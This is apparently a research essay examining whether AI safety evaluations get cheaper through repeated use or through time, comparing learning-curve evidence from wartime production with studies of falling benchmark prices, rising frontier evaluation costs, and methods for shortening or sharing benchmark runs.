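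The researchers assembled three sets of data. The most detailed contains monthly labour hours for 152 series of aircraft, ships, vehicles and other Ford products, partly from Ford's own archives. The second, from a formerly classified handbook, gives one unit cost from early in the war and one from late in the war for each of 523 munitions. The third contains price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. They estimated how much of the change in log cost was associated with the change in log experience and how much with the passage of time.

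| Data | Series used | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Munitions costs | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 | 7% | 54% |

The estimated fall per doubling already allows for time. Without a time trend, one version of the labour-hours regression gives a learning rate of 20 percent, the same as Wright's. In the published version of the study, from 2022, experience and outside progress contributed in "roughly similar proportions". Monthly output had little effect once the regressions included experience and time, so the wartime data do not support the hindcasts' apparent finding that economies of scale are important.

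The half-and-half split depends on how fast production grew. In the labour data, experience grew about 20 percent a month, so even a modest learning exponent produced large savings. If it had grown 5 percent a month with the same exponent and time trend, time would account for two-thirds of the decline instead of one-third. A forecaster should therefore carry over the estimates of b and h, if anything, rather than the 50 percent share.

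Even h may not transfer well. The time trend in the labour data is about 2.2 percent a month, or 23 percent a year, twice the total yearly decline in the price of solar panels. General scientific progress can hardly have been that fast, so some of the trend probably reflects mobilisation itself, including new labour-saving machinery. Peter Thompson found something similar for the Liberty cargo ships, where better data on capital showed that researchers had greatly overestimated learning by doing.

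The three datasets also differ in reliability. The labour results held up in most of the team's checks. In the contract data, the estimated effect of experience was not statistically significant once the regression included time, and it disappeared when each branch could have its own time trend, although the margins of error were wide. Nobody knows exactly how much experience manufacturers had before the war. Changing the assumed amount often gave time a larger role, but Lafond and colleagues could not raise time's share above about 70 percent without implausible assumptions.

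"Experience" in these regressions also includes anything else that grows with production of a particular weapon. The researchers could not find monthly research spending by product, so they cannot say whether workers learned on the job or engineers redesigned the process. This distinction matters a great deal to someone choosing between paying for more evaluations and paying engineers to improve them, though it may matter little to a funder who only wants to know whether a large order will lower future costs.

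Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers. Aircraft plants, for example, sent finished planes to separate centres to be fitted with weapons, which changed more often. The results are therefore more relevant to a fixed-capability evaluation than to a frontier evaluation. Even among fixed designs, the effect of experience varied widely. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped improving when production slowed, which contradicts a pure cumulative-use model, but that finding did not hold in the larger sample. Lafond and colleagues conclude that anyone planning to stimulate demand for a product should first check whether that product's costs have responded to experience.

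### Progress without production

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, studied 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly while there was no commercial production. They attribute the gains to deliberate research, which created new materials, changed processes and made device features smaller. A model based only on commercial output would have predicted no improvement.

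This is good evidence that progress does not require production, but it does not show that the passage of time alone produced the gains. Researchers had to do the work, and presumably built and tested many prototypes. Funk and Magee add that the same mechanisms can operate after a product reaches the market, but leave open how much these mechanisms contribute at that stage compared with production experience.

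Lafond and colleagues cite a study by Magee and others that used annual patent output as the measure of experience. In fields where patenting did not grow exponentially, costs still fell exponentially over time, so time predicted costs better than the learning curve did. Patents are a poor substitute for units produced, but this is one of the few cases where time and a measure of effort diverged enough to compare the two models.

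Thompson showed that a learning curve can easily appear where there is no learning. Lafond and colleagues describe his 2012 simulation, in which cost depended only on time and on random shocks that persisted from one period to the next, while demand responded to price. Standard regressions still found an effect of experience on cost.

Experiments show that individuals improve with repetition. The time people take to roll cigars or read inverted text falls with practice, roughly as a power law. Practice is the cause because the experimenter decides how much of it people get. It is harder to show that individual improvement explains why a firm's costs fall for years. A study of a car plant documented how workers on one shift passed what they had learned to the next, so learning does transfer within a firm.

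Research and production can also work together. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen examined products at a large chemical company and found that experience and cost were most closely linked where the company had run specific projects to improve the process. They argue that firms that expect to make a lot of something have more reason to invest in making it cheaply. A laboratory that expects to run an audit a thousand times would have the same incentive. It might automate the audit before the second run, and the cost would then have fallen because of expected use, with almost no contribution from past use.

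### Whose experience counts?

Wright's law treats every past unit as equally useful, no matter how old it is or who made it. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) found that in aircraft production, a firm's experience lost value over time and only partly carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. Memory chips seem to fit this assumption even less well. Lafond and colleagues report that another team found experience carrying over between generations for only two of seven chip models.

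If producers forget what they have learned, the cumulative-use model will predict costs that are too low after a pause or a redesign. When Lafond and colleagues allowed for forgetting in the wartime data, the share of the cost decline attributed to time tended to increase slightly. The wartime records span less than six years, which may have left little time for experience to fade. Safety teams that lose staff or rewrite their tests for each new AI model could forget more.

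A cost forecast can depend heavily on which experience the forecaster counts. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, April 2026) projects the cost of electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. An electrolyser's core, called the stack, comes in an older alkaline type and a newer type built around a membrane. The forecast for membrane stacks starts from about 24 gigawatts of installed capacity, nearly all of it alkaline, if experience with each type also lowers the cost of the other, and from about 1 gigawatt if it doesn't.

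Starting with less experience makes the projected cost fall faster. At a learning rate of 20 percent, halving the cost takes about 3.1 doublings, or 8.6 times the starting experience. That means reaching a total of roughly 9 gigawatts when starting from 1, or about 200 when starting from 24. Using the same learning rate throughout, Atouife and Jenkins estimate that bringing membrane stacks from $600 to $300 per kilowatt would take an investment of about $3 billion with separate learning and $60 billion with shared learning. Reaching $100 would take $41 billion with separate learning and more than $890 billion with shared learning.

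These projections rest on assumed scenarios, so they provide no evidence on whether time or use predicts costs better. They do show that anyone using Wright's law must decide which evaluations count as experience. Suppose evaluators have run 1,000 agent evaluations, including 20 runs of a new cyber test, and then run the new test 200 more times. With b = 0.5, the projected cost of the cyber test falls by 9 percent if all agent evaluations count and by 70 percent if only the cyber test counts. The example leaves out the effect of other people's evaluations, which would also lower the cost of the cyber test if learning is shared.

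Location can affect costs as much as design does. Atouife and Jenkins assume a 20 percent learning rate for factory-made stacks but only 10 percent for supporting equipment, engineering and construction, because learning in solar power was slower for the work around the panel than for the panel itself. Engineering and construction also depend on local labour and permits, so experience in one country may do little to lower costs in another.

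### Which technologies resemble safety tools?

The 51 products in Lafond and colleagues' comparison are chemicals, energy technologies, hardware, consumer durables and food, with chemicals heavily represented, and none is software. No product in the data resembles a whole safety tool, so a forecaster has to look for a comparison for each part of the tool's cost.

Computation is the easiest part to match to the historical data, which include earlier generations of the hardware it runs on. Transistors, memory chips and hard disks all became cheaper by more than a third every year, but their yearly shocks were large. With memory's K of 0.383 and a five-year record, a three-year forecast could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. Wright's law may well hold for chips, but the relevant experience is that of the whole chip industry. Safety evaluators buy too little of the industry's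 output to affect its learning, so for them the price of computation effectively follows a time trend.

Aircraft assembly data measure labour hours directly, so they suit forecasts of staff time for work that people repeat under a fixed protocol, such as reviewing transcripts for the same kinds of behaviour. They suit expert baselines less well. A wartime factory might build thousands of identical planes, but a specialist may attempt a set of test tasks only once, because having seen the answers would help on a second attempt. Setting up an evaluation inside a laboratory is more like engineering and building a hydrogen plant. I expect slower learning with this setup work because each laboratory has its own access rules and computer systems.

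The code that runs an evaluation has no close match in the production data. A factory worker who finds a faster method has to teach it to others, but an engineer who automates a step in a script can copy the improvement to every later run at almost no cost. The full saving is immediate and doesn't depend on how many times the team has run the test. Funk and Magee's cases of progress through deliberate research therefore look more relevant than assembly lines, though use still helps by showing which steps are worth automating.

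A frontier evaluation may have more in common with a power plant than with a chip, because the standard for an adequate one changes over time. American coal plants became more expensive as pollution control was added, and nuclear reactors have become more expensive worldwide as the industry gained experience, although Atouife and Jenkins cite evidence that South Korean builders lowered their costs with experience. A budget for frontier testing should therefore include a scenario in which the price rises, which neither Moore's law nor Wright's law will predict when fitted to a record of falling costs.

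## What has happened to the cost of evaluating AI systems?

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reaching a fixed score on a benchmark has become roughly five to ten times cheaper each year, while running the newest record-setting models on the same benchmarks has become three to eighteen times more expensive. The newest models cost more to run because they tend to be larger and to generate far more text per question. The falling price is the best available guide to the cost of fixed-capability evaluations, and the rising price is the best guide for frontier evaluations, but a safety evaluator's costs can differ considerably from both.

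### The price of a fixed score

Evaluators seldom publish what a run cost, so Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed it. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. The team took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark from the records of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and multiplied it by the lowest price per token available at the time. They recovered these prices from archived copies of a price-comparison site.

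The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, the mock AIME imitates a mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. There are 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

They then fitted this regression to each benchmark:

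log(price of a run) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t + error

The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), so a step from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than a step from 50 to 55. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a constant score, so −β₂ corresponds to m in the time-based formula. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, best-value models | 90 percent interval | Yearly price fall, all models |
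|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

A five- to tenfold fall a year means an m of 1.6 to 2.3, compared with about 0.5 for transistors. At that pace, a test that costs $10,000 today would cost between $10 and $80 in three years. However, the interval for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that most resembles an agent evaluation, includes a price rise.

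Part of the decline comes from competition between sellers rather than better technology. To exclude this effect, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so providers can't charge much more than their own computing costs. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on the mock AIME. After dividing out the fall in hardware costs, about 30 percent a year, the researchers attributed the remaining decline, roughly threefold a year, to better algorithms.

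"Algorithms" here covers whatever remains after accounting for hardware and competition, including better training data and training small models to imitate large ones. It could also include what companies learned from running models for millions of customers, so the threefold figure doesn't separate research from experience. The figure also depends heavily on the choice of models. Across all the open-weight models in the data, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that many developers were optimising for things other than cheap benchmark scores, such as speed.

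### Why other estimates differ so much

Epoch AI's earlier work tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score. It reports that this price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, reports that the yearly rate of decline ranged from ninefold to 900-fold depending on the benchmark and score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting how many tokens each model used, since a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps at length) can have a lower price per token and still cost more per question. They also used a later period and many more models.

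In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a new estimate that does count tokens. The cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The estimate combines five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes one example, the cost of getting 81 percent of GPQA Diamond questions right. OpenAI's o3 did this at $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004. That is a fall of around 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

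Costs also fall faster when a capability is new. They fell by about 66 percent a quarter (75-fold a year) just after a model first reached a given score, but by 32 percent a quarter (fivefold a year) two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar contrast when they grouped models by GPQA Diamond score. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Zhu (2026) found a far slower decline in *The Price of Intelligence*. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price per token changed across the market at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. Half of the total decline came in two months when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January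 to July 2026, the price did not fall.

| Source | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a given score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | One benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | One question at a given score, from the cheapest model | From 2023 | 13-fold |
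| Zhu | Tokens at a given capability, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Averaging over the market explains only part of the gap. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability threshold. Its price per token fell by 37 percent a year for a moderate threshold and 57 percent a year for a high one. Both declines are much slower than fivefold a year. The periods differ, and price per token excludes any saving from a model that needs fewer tokens to reach the same answer.

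Newer models can also need more tokens. The first version of *The Price of Intelligence* claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens faster than tokens got cheaper. Zhu has withdrawn that result. In the current version, even the direction of the trend depends on when the series starts. The log price per task rises by 0.31 a year in the series starting in April 2025 and by 0.79 in the one starting in September 2025, but falls by 0.48 in the one starting in March 2026. None of these trends is statistically distinguishable from zero. The token counts all date from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to earlier months. The two studies that matched each model's tokens to its score are therefore better evidence on the price per task, and both found steep declines.

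All four estimates rely on public benchmarks, whose questions can leak into training data. A model that has seen the questions scores higher without being more capable, which makes a given score look cheaper. Zhu flagged six benchmarks whose results differed by model release year in a way consistent with leakage. Excluding them reduced one version of the estimated annual price decline from 59 percent to 32 percent. Safety evaluators keep some of their tests private for this reason, so the price of a given score may fall more slowly on those tests than on public benchmarks.

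### Which price does a safety evaluator pay?

Most of these figures apply to a buyer who can switch to a cheaper model. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that businesses do switch. The share of American companies' usage that went to frontier models dropped from 53 to 45 percent between early August and September. This probably accounts for some of the fall in the average price they paid per million tokens, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. An evaluator who has to test a particular frontier model can't save money this way, and Zhu found that the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7 percent a year.

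Evaluators can save money by limiting how long the model works. If a new flagship model reaches an old danger threshold after a few minutes of reasoning, the evaluator can stop there, and the test may cost much less than it did with the first model that reached the threshold. But failure under a tight limit is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, because it might have succeeded with more time. Showing that a model has a dangerous capability can therefore get cheaper, but showing that it lacks one still requires an expensive run at or near full effort. Developers usually need to show this lack to argue that a model is safe to release.

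When a model helps with the testing, however, the evaluator is an ordinary buyer. PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, asks an AI agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and another model grades the results. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, estimates that running OpenAI's o1 model on all 20 papers costs about $8,000. Grading costs $1,320 with the small o3-mini model and would cost about $16,600 with o1. If the price of adequate grading fell fivefold a year for two years, grading would drop from $1,320 to $53, but the total cost would fall by only 14 percent because running the agent accounts for most of it.

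Some benchmarks also require a fixed amount of hardware time. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. According to the survey, this costs $2,700 for processor time and roughly another $2,800 for the model, o1-preview. If processor time gets 30 percent cheaper each year and the price of matching o1-preview falls fivefold each year, an evaluator who always uses the cheapest matching model would pay about $950 for the whole test after three years, nearly all of it for processor time. After that, the cost would fall only about as fast as processor prices, unless someone shortened the 24 hours, which would change the test.

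Evaluation costs may follow different trends for an outside auditor and the developer, even for the same model. Emberson and Roodman suggest that a company with a new capability can charge extra until competitors catch up, although they did not test this explanation. The auditor pays that premium, so its costs fall when the premium disappears, while the developer tests on its own hardware and saves only when computing gets cheaper.

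### What it costs to test the newest models

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the rise in frontier costs from the models that set a new record on each benchmark. Each benchmark has only five to seven such models, over about a year and a half, so the range of three- to eighteenfold a year is rough. They attribute the increase to larger models and longer reasoning. In their example, computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the cost of the best score rises tenfold.

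This increase occurred on benchmarks with fixed questions, so it excludes the cost of the harder tasks that evaluators add to a frontier evaluation. Records are an extreme case, though. Across all models, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, even as some runs came to cost thousands of dollars.

With a fixed budget for each run, evaluators would miss some of what the newest models can do. Among the best-value models, holding the cost of a run constant cuts the estimated yearly progress by roughly half on GPQA Diamond, but by only about 15 percent on the mock AIME and 20 percent on SWE-bench Verified. A budget cap would therefore distort some test results much more than others, and evaluators can't know which until they have paid for a few uncapped runs.

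The Hugging Face survey lists costs for a range of evaluations:

| Evaluation | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One commercial model on 42 sets of questions | $85 to $10,926 |
| GAIA | One agent on a set of general-assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | One pass through seven AI research tasks | $140 to $840 in processor time |
| MLE-bench | One attempt at each of 75 competitions | About $5,500 |
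| PaperBench | One attempt to reproduce 20 papers | About $9,500 |

Each row of this table describes a different product, so the table is not a price history running from a cheap question-and-answer benchmark to expensive agents. The most expensive HELM run cost more than PaperBench. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents under common conditions, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is around $4,400 per model, compared with about $3,300 for HELM, which cost roughly $100,000 for 30 models. HELM's cost per model covered 42 sets of questions in 2022, while the leaderboard's covered nine agent benchmarks a few years later, so the cost per model per benchmark rose from about $80 to about $490.

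Even within one benchmark, the evaluator's choices can affect cost as much as a year of price changes. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40 percent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 percent. A team that used the expensive combination one year and the cheaper one the next would record a ninefold fall in cost. To measure a real trend, the team would have to hold the scaffold, token budget and score constant.

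Most of these figures are for a single run of each task, which isn't enough to establish reliability. The survey cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's success rate fell from 60 percent on one run to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Running every task eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000 and the cost of a PaperBench evaluation to more than $75,000. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues report, the falling price of reaching a fixed score would offset an eightfold increase in about 11 to 15 months. For the newest models, the increase would add to costs that are already rising.

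Processor time can also be the smaller part of an evaluation's cost. RE-Bench comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and it compares AI agents with human experts who made 71 attempts at the same tasks. If each attempt took the full eight hours allowed and experts cost an assumed $100 an hour, their time would cost about $57,000, at least 68 times the cost of processor time for one pass by an agent. METR can reuse this baseline for later models until the tasks become too easy and it needs a new baseline on longer tasks. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, finds that as tasks get longer, a successful AI run is more likely to cost less than a given fraction of what a human would. Human baselines could therefore take up a growing share of the cost of frontier evaluations.

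Less has been published about what governments and laboratories spend on evaluations. The survey mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute has run agents for millions of steps to study the effect of extra computation, but doesn't give the cost. Cottier estimates that a thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. The prices above make this plausible, since a developer that ran PaperBench eight times on each of ten model versions in a year would spend $760,000 on that benchmark alone.

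### Expensive to test now, cheap to use soon

Cottier argues that the two trends together are a reason to pay for expensive tests. Models perform better the more computation they can use, and the price of a given capability falls quickly. An evaluator with a large budget can therefore see a capability today that many people will be able to afford within a year or two. A laboratory or government that skips these tests may not learn about the capability until it is already in wide use.

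How much warning the test provides depends on which price series is right. Suppose a model can carry out a harmful task for $1,000, and misuse would become common at $10. That hundredfold fall would take about 25 months if prices fell ninefold a year and 8 months if they fell 900-fold. It would take 22 months at Emberson and Roodman's average rate, and five and a half years at the rate Zhu found for the cheapest highly capable models. A person planning misuse will look for the cheapest model that works, so prices at the low end of the market matter more here than the average. Prices for new capabilities fall faster at first, which suggests a shorter warning.

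Epoch AI expects the growing use of computation at run time to be a less lasting economic burden than the philosopher Toby Ord had argued. It agrees that each use costs money, but points out that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very fast. This benefits ordinary customers, but it also means that the high price of a dangerous capability offers only temporary protection.

Cottier acknowledges that it is unclear whether prices will keep falling this fast. The argument also depends on expensive evaluations revealing what cheaper models will do later, and some don't. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5 percent of tasks right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6 percent. A large budget gives early warning only if evaluators also know how to get good performance out of the model.

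### What a trend over time can and can't support

All of these studies plot prices against dates, mainly because the records contain dates. Archived price pages have capture dates and models have release dates, but there is no public record of how many times people have run GPQA Diamond or how many tokens each provider has sold. The good fit of a time trend therefore isn't evidence against Wright's law, which would fit about as well if AI use grew steadily over the same months.

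The time-based model is still a reasonable choice for forecasting the price of computation, because safety evaluators' purchases hardly affect it. But none of these series measures the hours evaluators' staff spend setting up tests and reviewing transcripts.

The time-based model also assumes a constant rate of decline, but the evidence for this is much weaker. If the price of a new capability falls by 66 percent in its first quarter, a forecaster who extrapolates that rate for two years will predict a 5,600-fold fall. If the quarterly rate instead slows smoothly to 32 percent, as Emberson and Roodman's averages suggest, the price will fall about 350-fold, and the forecast will be 16 times too low. Zhu likewise warns that a rate fitted to a short period with a few large drops cannot be used to forecast later months.

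The slowdown isn't clear evidence for the cumulative-use model either. If people use a new capability heavily from the start and then settle at a constant volume, cumulative use doubles quickly at first and more slowly later, so Wright's law would also produce a decline that slows with age. But the same pattern would appear if competitors gradually reduced an initial price premium, or if engineers made the easiest savings first. These explanations are hard to tell apart without data on use.

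Extrapolating the frontier series is even riskier. After three years, a $1,000 evaluation would cost $27,000 if costs tripled each year and $5.8 million if they grew eighteenfold each year. Developers decide how much computation their models may use, and evaluators decide how much of it to pay for, so budgets will eventually limit the increase. A forecast of frontier costs has to account for those decisions, which neither the date nor past use determines.

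The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is one of the few projects with a public count of use. Its total had grown from 21,730 runs to 26,597 by April 2026, an increase of 22 percent. Even with a learning exponent of 0.5, that increase would lower unit cost by only about 10 percent. A drop of that size would be very hard to detect because the cost of a single benchmark on the leaderboard can vary several hundredfold between agents.

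## Does using safety tools make them cheaper?

Using safety tools probably makes them somewhat cheaper, but most of the documented savings come from better methods and cheaper computing. Nobody appears to have fitted a learning curve to safety tooling, so forecasters have no measured learning exponent to use in Wright's law. They can still ask whether past use, deliberate research or progress elsewhere lowers each part of a tool's cost.

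### How past results shorten a test

Suppose evaluators have already put several hundred models through a benchmark of 14,000 questions. Many of those questions turn out to be redundant, because nearly every model that gets one right also gets another right. The next model only needs to answer one question from each such group. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, turned this idea into a procedure. They describe each question by the list of earlier models that answered it correctly, and an algorithm groups the questions with similar lists. The new model answers the most typical question in each group, and its estimated score is

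Σ wᵢYᵢ

where Yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and wᵢ is the share of the benchmark's questions in that group.

Their preferred version uses item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams. It gives the probability that a model answers question i correctly as

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·θ + βᵢ))

Here θ is the model's abilities, αᵢ is the abilities the question requires, and βᵢ is its difficulty. Earlier models' results provide α and β for every question. The new model's answers to a few questions then provide θ, and the formula predicts its answers to the rest. When the new model specialised in a field such as biology or finance, grouping questions by α and β also worked better than grouping them by raw answer patterns.

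The team tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, using results from 395 models. They chose questions using the older models and tested the selection on the newest quarter of the models. With 100 questions instead of 14,000, a 140-fold reduction, the estimates were within about 2 percentage points of the true score on average. For a collection of six benchmarks with 29,000 questions, 180 were enough.

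Most of that saving doesn't depend on past results. For a model that gets half the questions right, a random sample of 400 questions would also miss the true score by about 2 points on average. Random sampling alone would therefore make the test about 35 times shorter, and the earlier models' results account for only the remaining factor of four. The same method shortened two other benchmarks by factors of only ten and eight, because they had fewer questions. More past results didn't obviously help. Maia Polo and colleagues reached similar accuracy on one benchmark with results from only 30 models, though the benchmarks differ too much for a clean comparison.

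Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, rely even less on past results. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, draws questions at random and uses earlier results only to determine how many questions it needs. A new model starts with a sample size of 20, which can rise to 50, 200, 1,000 and then the full set. Testing stops once the model clearly ranks too low for its exact position to matter. On seven new models, this gave nearly the same ranks as the full benchmark with up to 200 times less computing.

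The saving is smallest for the best models, because Flash-HELM requires the most precision at the top of the ranking. A laboratory testing a new flagship model would therefore save little. The approach could still suit safety screening if evaluators replaced the ranking with a danger threshold. Suppose a laboratory has 20 internal versions of a model, and a hundredth of the full test is enough to show that 18 are far below the threshold. Screening all 20 and fully testing the other two would cost as much as 2.2 full tests, about a ninth of the cost of fully testing all 20.

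Short tests are likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 1,000, an audit of 100 conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of detecting it. Evaluators need about 3,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance. An average error of 2 percentage points is acceptable for an exam score, but it is 20 times the rate of the dangerous behaviour in this example.

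### Why agent tests are harder to shorten

Hugging Face reports that compression cuts the cost of static tests by a factor of 100 to 200, but the cost of agent tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. The agent figure comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents have solved. A task that every agent solves, or that none solves, can't distinguish between them. The information a task gives about a new agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of agents that solve it, so it is highest when half of them do. The filter removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks on seven benchmarks, reducing their number by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, it would save about $95 of the $163 median cost of a run.

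The filter depends on past use, because somebody has to run about five to ten agents on the full benchmark before it is usable, and about fifteen before it is stable. But the savings don't follow Wright's law. The first ten runs cost the full price and later ones cost perhaps 58 percent less, whether the total is 20 runs or 2,000. A forecaster who fitted a learning curve across that drop would wrongly project further savings from each doubling of use.

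The filter is also better suited to leaderboards than to safety decisions. When Ndzomga tested short versions on agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, they still ranked the agents well, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but they predicted only 65 percent of the variation in the agents' actual scores, down from 90 percent. Ndzomga therefore advises against the method when evaluators need to make absolute claims about capability, and the claim that a model has crossed a danger threshold is absolute. The filter also discards the tasks that almost every agent fails, where a new dangerous capability would show up first.

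Evaluators can shorten agent tests without past results. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing tasks before anyone has run an agent on them. One of the best, an old technique from software testing, sorts tasks into categories by visible features such as length, subject and whether they include an error message, then takes one task from each category in turn. With this method, testing GPT 5.2 Codex on 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost $47 instead of $225, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points.

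That is nearly a fivefold saving, more than the history-based filter achieved. Asgari and colleagues also tested a version of that filter, and on eight of the ten benchmarks it estimated success rates less accurately than a random sample did. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they used the raw success rate on tasks of medium difficulty, which is bound to differ from the rate on the whole benchmark, whereas Ndzomga recommends a statistical correction. No method was reliably best. Sorting by category had a median error of 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 3.3 for random sampling, but on a set of programming contests its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2.

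Benchmark size also explains the gap between static and agent tests more simply than the difficulty of testing agents does. Most of the money went into oversized question sets, and agent benchmarks were never as oversized. Those in this comparison have between 45 and 607 tasks, so cutting even the largest to 100 can't save anything close to a factor of 140.

Other selection methods work better for finding failures. Asgari and colleagues asked a language model to rate the difficulty of each task and ran the hardest ones first. The typical agent failed 53 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks chosen this way, compared with 27 percent of a random selection, so evaluators would pay about half as much for each failure found if hard tasks cost no more to run. This saving may not carry over to safety audits, because failing to fix a software fault is different from behaving dangerously, and a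 model that can predict which tasks are hard may not be able to predict which conversations will go wrong.

Tests that involve training a model hardly shrink, because the processor time is part of the test. The Well, a benchmark for scientific machine learning, requires 80 training runs of 12 hours each to evaluate one new design, at a cost of about $2,400 according to Hugging Face. Processor time is also part of MLE-bench and other tests of whether an AI system can do machine-learning research.

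### Sharing results and software

Evaluations cost less when teams can reuse results that others have already produced. Hugging Face describes how a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, because most published results give only a single score, without the individual answers and settings that another team would need to build on the work. The networks in NAS-Bench-101, a collection of results for designing neural networks, took more than 100 years of processor time to train. Researchers can now look up comparisons that would otherwise each take from one hour to more than 100 hours of processor time.

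Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, aims to make this possible for evaluations of AI models. It provides a common format for results, along with software that converts existing records to that format. The software accepts logs from several widely used testing programs, including Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software. Such records also make item selection possible. Ndzomga could study agent benchmarks only because two leaderboards publish every agent's result on every task, which most benchmarks do not.

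Hugging Face claims that using each result from the expensive benchmarks twice would save more than all compression techniques combined. This seems too strong for agent tests, because using each result twice halves the cost per user and compression saves at least about as much. The claim is more plausible for tests that involve training, where compression saves almost nothing. The two savings multiply, so if an agent test is made 2.5 times shorter and two users share the results, each pays a fifth of the original price.

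Sharing results saves little on the first test of a new model, since there are no results to share yet. An outside auditor may also have good reasons to repeat a test rather than trust the developer's records. Sharing also makes learning curves harder to fit. When two auditors use one run instead of paying for two, the field gets the same information for half the money, but the number of runs grows more slowly. A forecaster who measures experience in runs would conclude that the field had learned less.

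Shared software lowers costs more directly. A team that writes a test in a common framework doesn't have to build its own logging or connect the model to its tools, and it benefits whenever another team fixes a fault. Hugging Face reports that errors in the testing environment occurred in roughly 40 percent of runs on two agent benchmarks. If every such error spoiled the run, evaluators would need an average of 1.7 attempts for each valid result, and removing the errors would cut the cost per valid result by 40 percent. Some of that saving would come from use, because engineers learn what to fix from failed runs. Once they had fixed all the errors, further runs would bring no more savings of this kind.

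Evaluators can also learn from past runs which settings waste money. In one $22,000 comparison that Hugging Face cites, the most expensive agent configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. Another study found that the most accurate configurations cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as more efficient ones with comparable real-world performance. A team with good records can pick the efficient configuration from the start, but it should first check that this configuration still brings out the model's dangerous capabilities.

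### Automated audits and safeguards

An automated audit can use the cheapest models that probe and grade well enough, so the cost of those models falls several-fold a year on most estimates. Better general-purpose models may also need fewer conversations to find a problem. Both savings count as autonomous progress.

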